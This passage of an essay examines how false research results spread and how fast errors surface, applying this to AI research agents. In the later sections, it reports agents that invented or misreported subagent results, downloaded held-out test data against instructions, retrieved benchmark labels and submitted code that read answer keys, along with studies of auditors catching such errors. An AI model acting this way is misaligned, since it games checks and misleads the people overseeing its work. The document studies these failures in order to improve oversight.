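The cost of a false lead sometimes can't be determined even after years of scrutiny. In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and colleagues at the University of Minnesota described amyloid-beta*56, a form of a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and reported that it impaired memory in rats. The neuroscientist Matthew Schrag later found signs of manipulated images. According to Freethought Blogs' *How to undermine Alzheimer's research* (2022), the journal *Science* investigated for six months, and the experts it consulted largely agreed with Schrag, who doubted more than 70 images in Lesné's papers. *Nature*, which had published the 2006 paper, retracted it in 2024.

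Freethought Blogs says the paper "set the field charging off in a specific direction", and the result did seem to offer direct evidence that amyloid causes memory loss. If the paper did divert much of the field, the cost could include a large part of what governments and companies spent on amyloid research after 2006.

The opposing view is that amyloid research would have looked much the same without the amyloid-beta*56 finding. Scientists had proposed amyloid as the cause of Alzheimer's long before, and by the early 1990s they knew that inherited mutations in the gene for the protein amyloid comes from could cause the disease early in life. The amyloid drugs that later reached patients did not target amyloid-beta*56. On this view, the loss was mainly the work on amyloid-beta*56 itself.

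The opposing view is more convincing about the field as a whole, because a 2006 paper cannot explain a commitment to amyloid that began in the previous century. But the paper may have helped to keep money and people in amyloid research when other results were disappointing. Nobody has shown how much it did, so this case is a poor basis for estimating the harm from a typical false positive.

### How a false claim becomes accepted

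A claim can gain authority without new evidence. Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) mapped the citations behind a belief about the cause of a muscle disease and described three ways this happens. Citation bias is citing papers that support a belief and neglecting those that weaken it. Amplification occurs when papers with no data of their own, such as reviews, repeat the belief and make it look better supported. Invention includes citing a hypothesis as if it were a fact.

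In *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, surgeons mapped the citations among 72 papers on removing colorectal cancer that has spread to the lungs, including 51 that followed up patients after surgery. The papers cited one another heavily, but the article that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations. The number of supportive papers is therefore a poor measure of how strong the evidence is, though this does not show that the operation is useless.

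Unpublished failures can have the same effect even when everyone cites fairly. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen et al., 2016) models a scientific community that revises its belief in a claim after each published result. Once the belief is strong enough, the community treats the claim as a fact and stops testing it. In the model, false claims often become accepted unless journals publish enough of the negative results.

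In a simple version of the model, each experiment has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. A reported success should then multiply the odds that a claim is true by 18, and a reported failure should divide them by 9.5. If the claim is false and scientists test it 1,000 times, about 50 tests will succeed by luck and 950 will fail. If journals publish every success but only 5% of the failures, readers will see about 50 successes and 48 failures. One success and one failure together multiply the odds by 18/9.5, or about 1.9, so belief in the false claim grows. Five successes and five failures raise its apparent probability from 20% to 86%.

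In this example, belief in the false claim grows on average unless journals publish at least 7% of the failures. If the real false positive rate is 30% but readers still assume 5%, that threshold rises to about 55%.

Readers who know that failures are missing can discount the successes they see, which the simple version leaves out. But they would need to know roughly how many failures are missing. Nissen and colleagues suggest the more practical remedy of making negative results easier to publish as a claim nears acceptance.

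### Why an average misleads

The serotonin gene and amyloid-beta*56 are famous partly because so many people worked on them, so they aren't typical of false results. Larger samples show that most false results attract little work. Of the 1,330 retracted trials that Xu and colleagues studied, only 312 (23.5%) ever entered a meta-analysis. Those 312 entered an average of 13 meta-analyses each, so the average across all 1,330 was about three.

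Other counts also have a long tail, with a few papers making up much of the total. Of the papers Horbach and Halffman counted, more than 2,600 had over 100 citations each, including 46 with over 1,000. The papers with over 100 citations make up 8% of the total but must account for at least 300,000 of the roughly 500,000 citations. In Steen's sample, 6,573 patients were treated in studies retracted for fraud, and one of those studies, on bleeding after childbirth, included 2,161 patients.

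When a few false positives cost far more than the rest, the average cost is hard to use and hard to estimate. Suppose that out of 100 false positives, 90 cost a laboratory nothing beyond the original task, nine cost $120,000 each, and one costs $5 million because many teams build on it. The average loss is about $61,000, but none of the 100 costs close to that amount. A laboratory that reviewed 20 of its past false positives would also have an 82% chance of missing the $5 million kind. It would then estimate the average at about $11,000, less than a fifth of the true figure.

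A better approach is to ask how likely a particular result is to end up in the tail. Prominence is one clue. *Retracted Publications in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery* reports that 53 retracted papers on ear, nose and throat medicine were each cited by 0 to 38 papers, and that those in more influential journals tended to be cited by more (a correlation of 0.43). The serotonin case suggests two other clues: any group that already had DNA samples could extend the finding cheaply, and it fitted what many psychiatrists already believed about serotonin.

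*The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research* (Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe, 2015) gives the best-known estimate of the total cost, which is that the United States spends about $28 billion a year on preclinical research that others cannot reproduce. This figure covers the cost of producing the results, not the cost of follow-up work. It also includes results that may be true but that other laboratories can't repeat, for example because the paper left out part of the method. Dividing it by the number of false papers would therefore not show how much an additional false positive costs the people who act on it.

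These counts also leave out the better ideas that nobody tested. For example, the belief that stress and acid caused stomach ulcers delayed research on the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*.

### What carries over to research agents

Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that agents will inherit old false claims and spread them again, because they learn about earlier research from the same papers as people do. For example, psychologists widely believed that using self-control drains a limited supply of it, until a large replication found little support for the effect. An agent that retrieves mainly the older papers could propose new experiments on the effect even if it invented no facts or sources.

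Chauhan measures the problem as the gap between the share of claims that papers report as successful and the share that are true. In psychology, papers report about 92% of hypotheses as successful, while 36% of findings held up in a well-known replication of 100 studies, a gap of 56 percentage points. This estimate is rough because a true finding can fail to replicate.

Chauhan then proposes that agents multiply the distortion by 1.4 when searching for papers, 1.3 when writing a summary and 1.2 during automated review, for a total of 2.18. These multipliers are assumptions that Chauhan chose after reading about related biases, and nobody has measured them in a working research agent. Chauhan also defines each multiplier as at least 1, so the calculation cannot show whether agents amplify or reduce the distortion. An agent that deliberately searched for failed replications might reduce it.

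A test cited by Chauhan gives the argument some direct support. ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers, and none mentioned the problem. That model is now old, and a current agent that looks up each paper's status should do better. A laboratory can easily check this by giving its agent a few retracted papers.

Agents can also create false agreement among themselves. Chauhan describes how several agents could draw on the same flawed papers, and a later agent could then count their reports as independent evidence. The 450 serotonin studies and the ALVA-31 experiment suggest the danger is real, because in both cases repetition increased confidence without removing the shared error. Ten agents that share a model and evaluation code may provide little more evidence than one.

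Papers that are easy to produce could also weaken outside checks. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a community in which authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to win acceptance, while reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Easily produced papers increase the reviewers' workload, which makes superficial review more attractive and so rewards more papers of the same kind. The model uses illustrative inputs and does not predict that this will happen, but it gives a reason not to treat acceptance by an automated reviewer as an independent check.

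The human figures for time to correction are much less useful for agents, whose errors may be found far sooner or later than a journal's. What we know about the effect of missing failures applies better. A laboratory that reads only its agents' successes is in the same position as the readers in Nissen's model, but unlike a journal, it can use software to record every run automatically. If 20 agents have tried an idea and one reports success, the other 19 results should appear next to that report before anyone decides to build on it.

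## How quickly agents' errors come to light

A false result keeps costing money until someone finds the error. In the example of directions A and B, it costs $15,000 a week. Human scientists have taken between months and decades to correct false leads. Agents can often rerun an experiment within hours, which should expose errors sooner, but they can also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of follow-up experiments.

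### The chance of exposure per week

Suppose every week of follow-up work has the same chance, p, of exposing an error. The mean time to discovery is then 1/p weeks, which is two weeks if p is 50% and 20 weeks if p is 5%. The actual delay varies widely. With p at 5%, half of all errors come to light within 14 weeks, but about one in ten lasts longer than 45 weeks.

This table applies the model to the eight-week example, assuming that the laboratory switches to B at the end of the week in which it finds the error:

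| Chance of exposure per week | Mean time to discovery | Errors still undiscovered after 8 weeks | Average loss over the 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 weeks | 0.4% | $30,000 |
| 20% | 5 weeks | 17% | $62,000 |
| 5% | 20 weeks | 66% | $101,000 |
| 1% | 100 weeks | 92% | $116,000 |

The losses differ less than the delays because the example stops after eight weeks. If the laboratory kept working on A until it found the error, and always had an alternative as good as B, the average loss would be $30,000 at 50% and $300,000 at 5%. Raising the chance of exposure therefore helps most when the chance is low. An increase from 5% to 10% shortens the mean delay by ten weeks, while an increase from 50% to 55% shortens it by about a day.

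A week's work exposes an error only if it includes a test that a false result would fail, and someone recognises the failure and acts on it. If half of all weeks include such a test and people act on 40% of the failures, the weekly chance of exposing the error, p, is 20%. If every follow-up experiment reuses the flawed test behind the original result, p stays at zero.

The higher p is, the more reassuring it is when follow-up finds no problems. For the agent with a 30% false positive rate, 43% of reported successes are true. If p is 50%, only one in 16 of its false results would survive four weeks of follow-up, so a reported success that survives has a 92% chance of being real. If p is 5%, 81% of its false results would survive, and the chance rises only to 48%.

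Some errors are easier to find than others. If half have a 50% chance of exposure each week and half have a 5% chance, the mean delay is 11 weeks. Using the average chance of 27.5% for every error would give a mean delay of under four weeks, which is far too low. After four weeks, more than 90% of the remaining errors are those with a 5% chance of exposure.

A laboratory could measure p by inserting known errors into the early results of an old project and having agents repeat the follow-up work. Suppose six of ten errors come to light, after delays that add up to 18 weeks, and the other four are still undetected when the eight-week trial ends. The errors have been in use for a total of 18 + 32 = 50 weeks, so p is 6/50, or 12% per week, and the mean delay is about eight weeks. Counting only the six discovered errors would give a mean of three weeks. Ordinary project records understate the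 delay in the same way, because they contain only the errors that someone found.

### A society of 936 agents

The broadest test of how agents correct one another is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Maier (2026) describes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. The human operators provided hardware, budgets and research topics, and were supposed to leave coding, debugging and editing to the agents. The agents wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server, exchanged about 9,500 messages and reviewed one another's work.

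Errors should have been unusually easy to expose in this community. Most experiments used language models of at most 14 billion parameters that anyone can download, so other agents could check a result by running the code. A ledger also linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of posting a headline result. This shows that agents sometimes look for their own mistakes without a human telling them to, but we can't calculate what share of errors came to light without knowing how many the agents failed to correct.

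Conditions in the community may have encouraged agents to correct themselves. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The first laboratory also had a structured process for replicating results. When two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' papers with human papers from the same months, the agents' papers scored about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour. But the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, and papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. In laboratories without a structured replication process, the share of agents that correct themselves may be lower than a third.

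In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal with an agent as editor and other agents as referees. When the referees stopped work because of a problem with their credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found that the code didn't match the claims in any of them. One paper's verifier looked up the answer key, another's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third's script filled in the right answer when its method failed.

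Another agent checked its own submission 100 seconds after the editor's warning. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. The reported accuracy was 91.7%, but without the leaked answers it was 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. The correction took less than two minutes once the agent looked for a leak, but it might never have looked if the referees had been working normally.

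### Reading a paper and running its code

The journal's ordinary referees read only the text of a paper. Their 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or about four cents each. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. They were therefore 1.1 times as likely to raise the objection to a flawed draft as to a corrected one. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found about the same likelihood ratio for a language model that judged projects from their papers alone.

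The referees were partly right about the corrected drafts, since a disclosed weakness is still a weakness. But as the journal's editor put it, text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", and someone deciding whether to trust a result needs to know whether its weaknesses were disclosed.

The referees' objections became much more useful when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the data deposited with the papers. Testing the major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%). Testing the minor ones did so in 24 of 120 (20%), so a reader who ignored the minor criticisms would have missed about a quarter of the cases in which the conclusion failed. A text-only review is therefore more useful as a list of tests to run than as a final judgment on the paper.

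How quickly an error comes to light also depends on what gets rerun. Agents in the community audited headline findings by recalculating them from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. That rules out copying errors and invented numbers, but it can't detect a leaked answer key, because the saved output already contains the inflated score.

Adding reviewers helps less if they share the same weaknesses. Ahmad and colleagues found that many of the agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model families. If ten independent reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting an error, the chance that all ten miss it is about 3%. If all ten would spot the same errors, the chance is 70%, the same as for a single reviewer.

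The agents were weakest at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. Like other false negatives, this error may go uncorrected for a long time because it discourages follow-up work. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case they plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on their model access and presented the pattern as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

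Ahmad and colleagues also found that chains of citations in the community, in which one study cites another that cites a third, were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. A false result in such a community would probably not gather hundreds of dependent studies the way the serotonin gene did. But shallow chains also mean that few later experiments rely on a result, so there are fewer failures that could reveal it is false. Twelve weeks may have been too short for longer chains to form.

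### Seeing the evidence and keeping the conclusion

A failed test exposes an error only if someone changes course because of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* closely tracked how agents responded to evidence against their conclusions, though it covers only two projects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 in model fees to work on the research question of an unpublished machine learning paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

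One project was to find out whether a language model's personality traits could be adjusted separately by changing its weights, the numbers set during training. The other was to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. In both, the agent sent its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. Over about 15 rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

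The agent working on the detector tried and rejected six approaches within the first 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that no detector of the required kind could exist, and it spent the rest of the project refining that argument. One of the human authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few attempts does not show that every attempt would fail.

The agents gave up claims that their own experiments contradicted. Late in the personality project, the agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's headline claim. Subagents, which handle parts of the work, invented or misreported a result five times. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents and caught all five. In these projects, misreported numbers therefore seem to have been likely to come to light, while poor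 research designs were very unlikely to.

The order of the experiments also delayed the discovery of errors. The detector project ended with a simpler method that scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On real changes it scored 0.60. The agent tested real changes only in its final experiments, so it learned how weak the method was when it had little time left to respond. Running the most demanding test first would have raised the weekly chance of exposing the problem early in the project, without extra work.

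The set-up may have made the agents look more stubborn than they otherwise would. They had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. The human graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. But when the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures.

Larger tests have had similar results. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) gave agents biological data and then edited the data. Harmless edits, such as shuffling the order of cells and genes, left 98% of the answers unchanged, the same as rerunning the agent. But when the edits removed the evidence behind the correct answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing but mostly failed to act on it. Even reversing the evidence often did not change the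 answer. This may be because the models had already learned the published findings, in which case the problem might be smaller in research where nobody knows the answer yet.

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study that annotated every step of 619 scientific reasoning tasks. Agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks. When evidence contradicted their output, they successfully revised the output only 26% of the time. If that figure applied to follow-up work that produced contradictory evidence every week, an error would take almost four weeks on average to come to light, instead of one.

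### Auditors with and without the full record

An error is easier to expose if an auditor can see how the agent reached its result. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this with a research agent that saves every query, analysis and version of its code. They took 50 claims from the agent's work on classifying stars, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked another AI system to find the altered ones. This auditor's F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the auditor flags most of the altered claims and few of the sound ones.

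An auditor based on GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging all 50 claims without reading them would have scored 0.67, so the auditor with only the report must have missed most of the altered claims. A better model or a longer review could not plausibly make this much difference, because a false number in a well-written report looks the same as a true one.

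Auditors can miss errors when the evidence in a record is hard to find. Queen and colleagues ran the same test on records from two other agents, and the auditors did worse. In one record, a report overstated the coverage of a set of measurements as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they read pointed to another file for the true figure. In the other record, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. Without that warning, a reader would not know to correct for the winner's curse.

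The audit agents also helped human reviewers find errors. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find errors that Queen and colleagues had inserted into a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, while the four who could also question an audit agent found an average of 3.5. Eight people are too few to measure the size of the benefit, and the researchers were testing their own system, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that an hour with only the paper and its code is a weak check on a long agent project.

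These auditors looked for claims that contradicted the record. If an agent runs a flawed experiment and reports it accurately, the claim and the record agree. The 0.965 therefore estimates how well an auditor can catch misreporting, and the chance of catching a flawed experiment could be much lower.

### Why a clear metric speeds discovery

Capability research tries to make AI systems better at tasks, while alignment research tries to make them behave as people intend. Errors often come to light sooner in capability research because the next step produces a measurement that will fall short if the earlier result was false. If an agent wrongly reports that a change makes training 20% faster, the next team trains a larger model with the change, times it and sees no speedup. One properly repeated training run may be enough to expose the error.

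Suppose an agent wrongly reports that a training method makes a model less deceptive. The next team uses the method and sees few lies in its tests. It would get the same result if the model had learned to be honest only in situations like those in the tests. The error might not come to light until the model deceives someone in an untested situation, and even then nobody might notice.

The personality project shows how a doubtful measure can hide an error. The agent used a fixed list of words to measure how verbose a model was, and its AI reviewer asked whether the list measured the topic of the text instead. One of the human authors also called the measure "potentially circular". A follow-up study that used the same list would probably confirm the original result whether or not the trait had changed.

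Agents also seem to have worse judgment where feedback is slow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on a range of tasks for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are still improving rapidly at tasks such as coding, where a program can check the answer.

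Agents may be worse at recognising errors in research without a clear metric, probably because of how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is straightforward when success can be checked automatically. It is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, and Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example. Such research may also have fewer experiments that can expose an error.

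The 936 agents tended to choose work of this kind. Their most popular topic was continual learning, teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Maier reports that 76% of human papers on the subject proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built themselves. Other researchers have a reason to try a fix that is reported to beat the best existing method, and those who try it will find out if it doesn't work. They have much less reason to check a diagnosis that applies only to its author's own test environment.

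Errors can take a long time to discover even when the metric is clear, because agents can game the metric. When Queen and colleagues compared agents on predicting the effects of protein mutations, they had to exclude Kosmos because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. Their own agent downloaded held-out test data in one run, despite instructions not to. More tests on the same benchmark would have reproduced the inflated scores, so the weekly chance that such tests would expose the problem was close to zero. An audit agent found the download by tracing the source of the agent's cached predictions. The system had saved its state after every round, so the researchers could resume from the end of round 5 with stricter controls.

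Some alignment research also has clear tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong project among the tasks that a program can score automatically. When Anthropic's researchers tried the agents' methods on coding and on a production model, the scores showed the methods' limits as directly as a failed speed test would have. By contrast, designing a good evaluation of an AI system's capabilities has no automatic score, so METR's staff had to judge the models' attempts.

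## Estimating the loss from abandoned alternatives

The loss from wrongly choosing A was easy to calculate in the earlier example because direction B had a known expected value of $120,000. Usually nobody knows what the abandoned direction was worth, and once a laboratory drops it, nobody runs the experiments that would show its value. Follow-up work may eventually expose a false lead, but it gives no information about the abandoned directions, so a good one can go unexplored for years.

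### Ten directions, one of them good

Suppose a laboratory has ten possible directions. One is good, nine are dead ends, and nobody knows which is which. An agent tests them in random order for $2,000 each, and the laboratory commits to the first one the agent reports as a success. When a direction is good, the agent reports a success 90% of the time.

The laboratory ends up with the good direction only if the agent correctly rejects every dead end that comes before it and then recognises the good one. If the good direction is fourth in line and the false positive rate is 5%, the chance of this is 0.95³ × 0.9, or 77%. With a false positive rate of 30%, it is 0.7³ × 0.9, or 31%. Averaging over all ten possible positions gives these results:

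| | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on the good direction | 72% | 29% |
| Settles on a dead end | 21% | 70% |
| Gets no reported success | 6% | 0.4% |
| Average number of directions tested | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The worse agent reports a success after 2.7 tests on average instead of 5.1, which saves the laboratory about $4,800 and makes the agent look more efficient. But if the good direction is worth $500,000 and the dead ends are worth nothing, the agent's lower chance of finding the good direction costs the laboratory about $215,000 on average.

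The laboratory's records wouldn't show this loss. In 68% of cases with the 30% agent, the laboratory commits to a dead end before testing the good direction. In about 3% of cases, it tests the good direction, fails to recognize it and then settles on a dead end.

Testing all ten directions before choosing would help only if the laboratory could tell the true success from the false ones. The 30% agent would report an average of 2.7 false successes, and a laboratory that picked at random among the reported successes would still get the good direction 29% of the time.

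Going back to the list helps much more. Suppose the laboratory always recognizes a dead end eventually and then resumes testing where it stopped. It would find the good direction 90% of the time with either agent, so false positives would delay the discovery instead of preventing it. On average, 4.5 dead ends come before the good direction, and the 30% agent would report 1.35 of them as successes. If the laboratory needs 20 weeks to expose each false positive, the average delay is 27 weeks with the 30% agent and 4.5 weeks with the 5% agent. If it needs two weeks, the delays are 2.7 weeks and about three days.

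This only works if the laboratory has kept the list and still has the people and money to use it. It also doesn't help in the 10% of cases in which the agent tests the good direction and reports a failure, because the laboratory has no reason to test that direction again.

### Researchers who share their results

Other researchers might keep working on an abandoned direction, but they can also all abandon it. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007), a philosophy paper, gives an example of four medical researchers with a well-understood old treatment and a new one that might be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so two of them try the new one.

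Suppose the new treatment is better, but both experiments count slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. When all four researchers see both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone now prefers the old treatment. Working on it reveals nothing about the new one, so they never find out that they were wrong. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this outcome is not rare.

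If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 56%. She would have run another experiment, which might have corrected the error.

In this model, if early results make a worse new treatment look better than the old one, the researchers who adopt it keep producing evidence about it, and the group eventually corrects the mistake by returning to the old one. But abandoning a better treatment can be permanent, because researchers then stop producing evidence about it. A false positive from a research agent can combine the two mistakes, since the laboratory gathers evidence about the false lead but none about the alternatives.

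Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, each researcher saw only the results of two neighbours, while in others everyone saw all the results. The groups that shared all their results reached agreement much faster but were more likely to abandon the better treatment. In groups of six, about four times as many researchers changed treatments after a disappointing round under full sharing as under the most reliable arrangement.

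*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limited sharing helps only in a narrow range of conditions. It describes Zollman's 2007 model and a 2010 version, in which he argued that a community benefits from keeping a variety of opinions for a while, through limited communication or through members who are hard to persuade. In both models the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate to 51%, limited sharing improved the chance of choosing correctly by less than 2 percentage points, with ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients per round. At 52.5% the benefit disappeared.

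Larger groups also had less to gain from limited sharing. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between treatments, groups that shared everything chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took an average of 20 rounds. Groups that shared only with neighbours chose correctly every time but took 1,977 rounds, a delay few laboratories would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

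Limited sharing therefore helps mainly when a group is small, has little data and is comparing options that perform almost equally. In the model, a wrong choice between such options does little harm per patient, because a success rate of 50% instead of 50.1% means one fewer success per 1,000 patients. But research directions can look almost equal in early tests and still differ greatly in value, as when two training methods perform alike on small models and only one works on large ones. Small teams of agents that run one or two seeds per idea may well be in the range where this effect matters.

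Rosenstock and colleagues recommend remedies other than withholding data, because that seems a strange response to a shortage of data. A group can share all its data and still demand more evidence before it drops an option, or keep some members working on options that look worse. In a related model, full sharing did worse than limited sharing when researchers tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but better when they tried it 35% of the time.

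These remedies deal with bad luck, which is the only source of error in the models. They would not help if all the agents used the same flawed test.

### Stomach ulcers and the missing bacterium

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. For about three decades, most researchers studied stomach acid, and doctors treated ulcers with antacids and surgery. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium that is the main cause of ulcers. Their idea was at first dismissed as crazy (Derek Lowe, cited in Zimmer, 2005, *A Prize Bug*), but they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

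Palmer's result was a false negative about the bacterial theory. It favoured the acid theory by making its main rival look wrong, without adding any evidence for the acid theory itself. Zollman used this case in 2010 to illustrate the model, arguing that the study was too influential and that, if fewer people had read or believed it, the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner.

The historical evidence doesn't support that explanation well. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The sample leaves out other languages and may have missed some papers, but the difference is large enough that researchers had probably abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer's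 study.

Researchers had several reasons for abandoning the hypothesis that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Early supporters had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. Many doctors came to see stress as a cause. Treatments that reduced acid also helped patients, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion remained the most effective treatment until the late 1970s.

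Some evidence for bacteria continued to appear. Before Palmer's study, two researchers had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned about the staining method that Palmer later used. Palmer cited their paper. Others found bacteria in stomachs after 1954 but assumed they played no part in the disease. An abandoned theory can stay abandoned even when relevant evidence turns up by accident, because few people are looking for that evidence and those who find it may explain it away.

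Radomski and colleagues also argue that other historical examples of Zollman's effect would be hard to find. When a widely read result is wrong, many people can notice the error, and the usual outcome is a controversy in which some researchers keep supporting the rejected theory. The ulcer case is good evidence that science can neglect a correct theory for decades, but weak evidence that sharing one misleading result caused the neglect.

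### How a true result can narrow the search

The acid treatments worked, which may have made the search for a better explanation seem less urgent. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a true report of a moderately good option can discourage people from finding the best one. The effect is named after the story of someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

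In their online experiment, 180 participants searched for gems in groups of five. Each group saw five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (60% chance), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). In one version, these were worth 1, 6 and 11 points. Players took turns choosing a mountain, and several could choose the same one without reducing its value. After everyone had chosen, the group saw which gems were in the chosen mountains. The players then chose again, with the gems in the same places, and earned the total from both rounds. In some games, they knew from the start what one mountain contained.

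Suppose that mountain contains a ruby. A player who takes it in both rounds gets 12 points. An unexplored mountain is worth 4 points on average and has a 20% chance of containing a diamond, which the player can take in the second round. Otherwise the player can return to the ruby. Exploring therefore earns an average of 4 points in the first round and 7 in the second, for a total of 11, so the ruby is the better choice for each individual player.

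Taking a known ruby is a worse choice for the group than exploring. A player who explores loses 1 point on average, but the other four each gain 1 point because they can also take any diamond the explorer finds. If nobody knows what any mountain contains, the five players have no reason to avoid exploring. If each tries a different mountain, they average about 13 points, compared with 12 if they all take a known ruby.

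The participants behaved much as this calculation predicts. Revealing a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains they explored by 38.6 percentage points, compared with games in which they knew nothing at the start. It also reduced their chance of finding a diamond, when there was one, by 56%, and their earnings by about 5%. Revealing a diamond greatly increased earnings, while revealing a topaz had no significant effect.

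A false report would do more damage. Suppose the players believe that a mountain contains a ruby, but it contains a topaz. If all five choose it, they get 1 point each in the first round. In the second round they know nothing about the four remaining mountains, so they average 4 points, for a total of 5. With no report, players facing the same mountains would have averaged 11.7. The false report reduces each player's expected score by more than half, mostly because nobody explored other mountains while there was still time to use what they found.

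The effect of a true report depends on how much players lose by making the same choice. When only the first three players on a mountain could earn anything from it, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, but it still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points. When only one player could profit from each mountain, revealing a ruby had no significant effect.

Choosing research directions inside a laboratory is more like the original game, because every team can use a method that one team discovers. But a laboratory can solve the problem more easily than five strangers can, because it benefits from every discovery. It can therefore assign some agents to explore even when each agent would score higher by following the leader. An agent that has to maximize its own score is in the same position as a player in the game.

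Hoelzemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in research on the genes behind 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, they were 16 percentage points less likely to make a major breakthrough afterwards than if all the early candidates had looked weak. Finding such a gene delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years.

A 1982 study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and the gene APOA1. Research then concentrated on that gene, and scientists did not identify the real cause, mutations in ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, found only weak candidates, and scientists searched more widely and found the responsible gene in 1991.

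Diseases with several moderately important genes may have no decisive one, which would produce the same pattern without any streetlight effect. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study genes shared with mice first, because those experiments are cheaper. Whether such a gene is important for a given disease is partly chance, and comparisons based on this chance variation confirmed the result. This makes a causal effect more likely, although it doesn't show that the delay would be as long for research agents.

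### Agents that see one another's results

Research agents can crowd together too. Ahmad and colleagues' study of 936 agents included controlled trials of score sharing, and Maier reports that agents who saw one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring.

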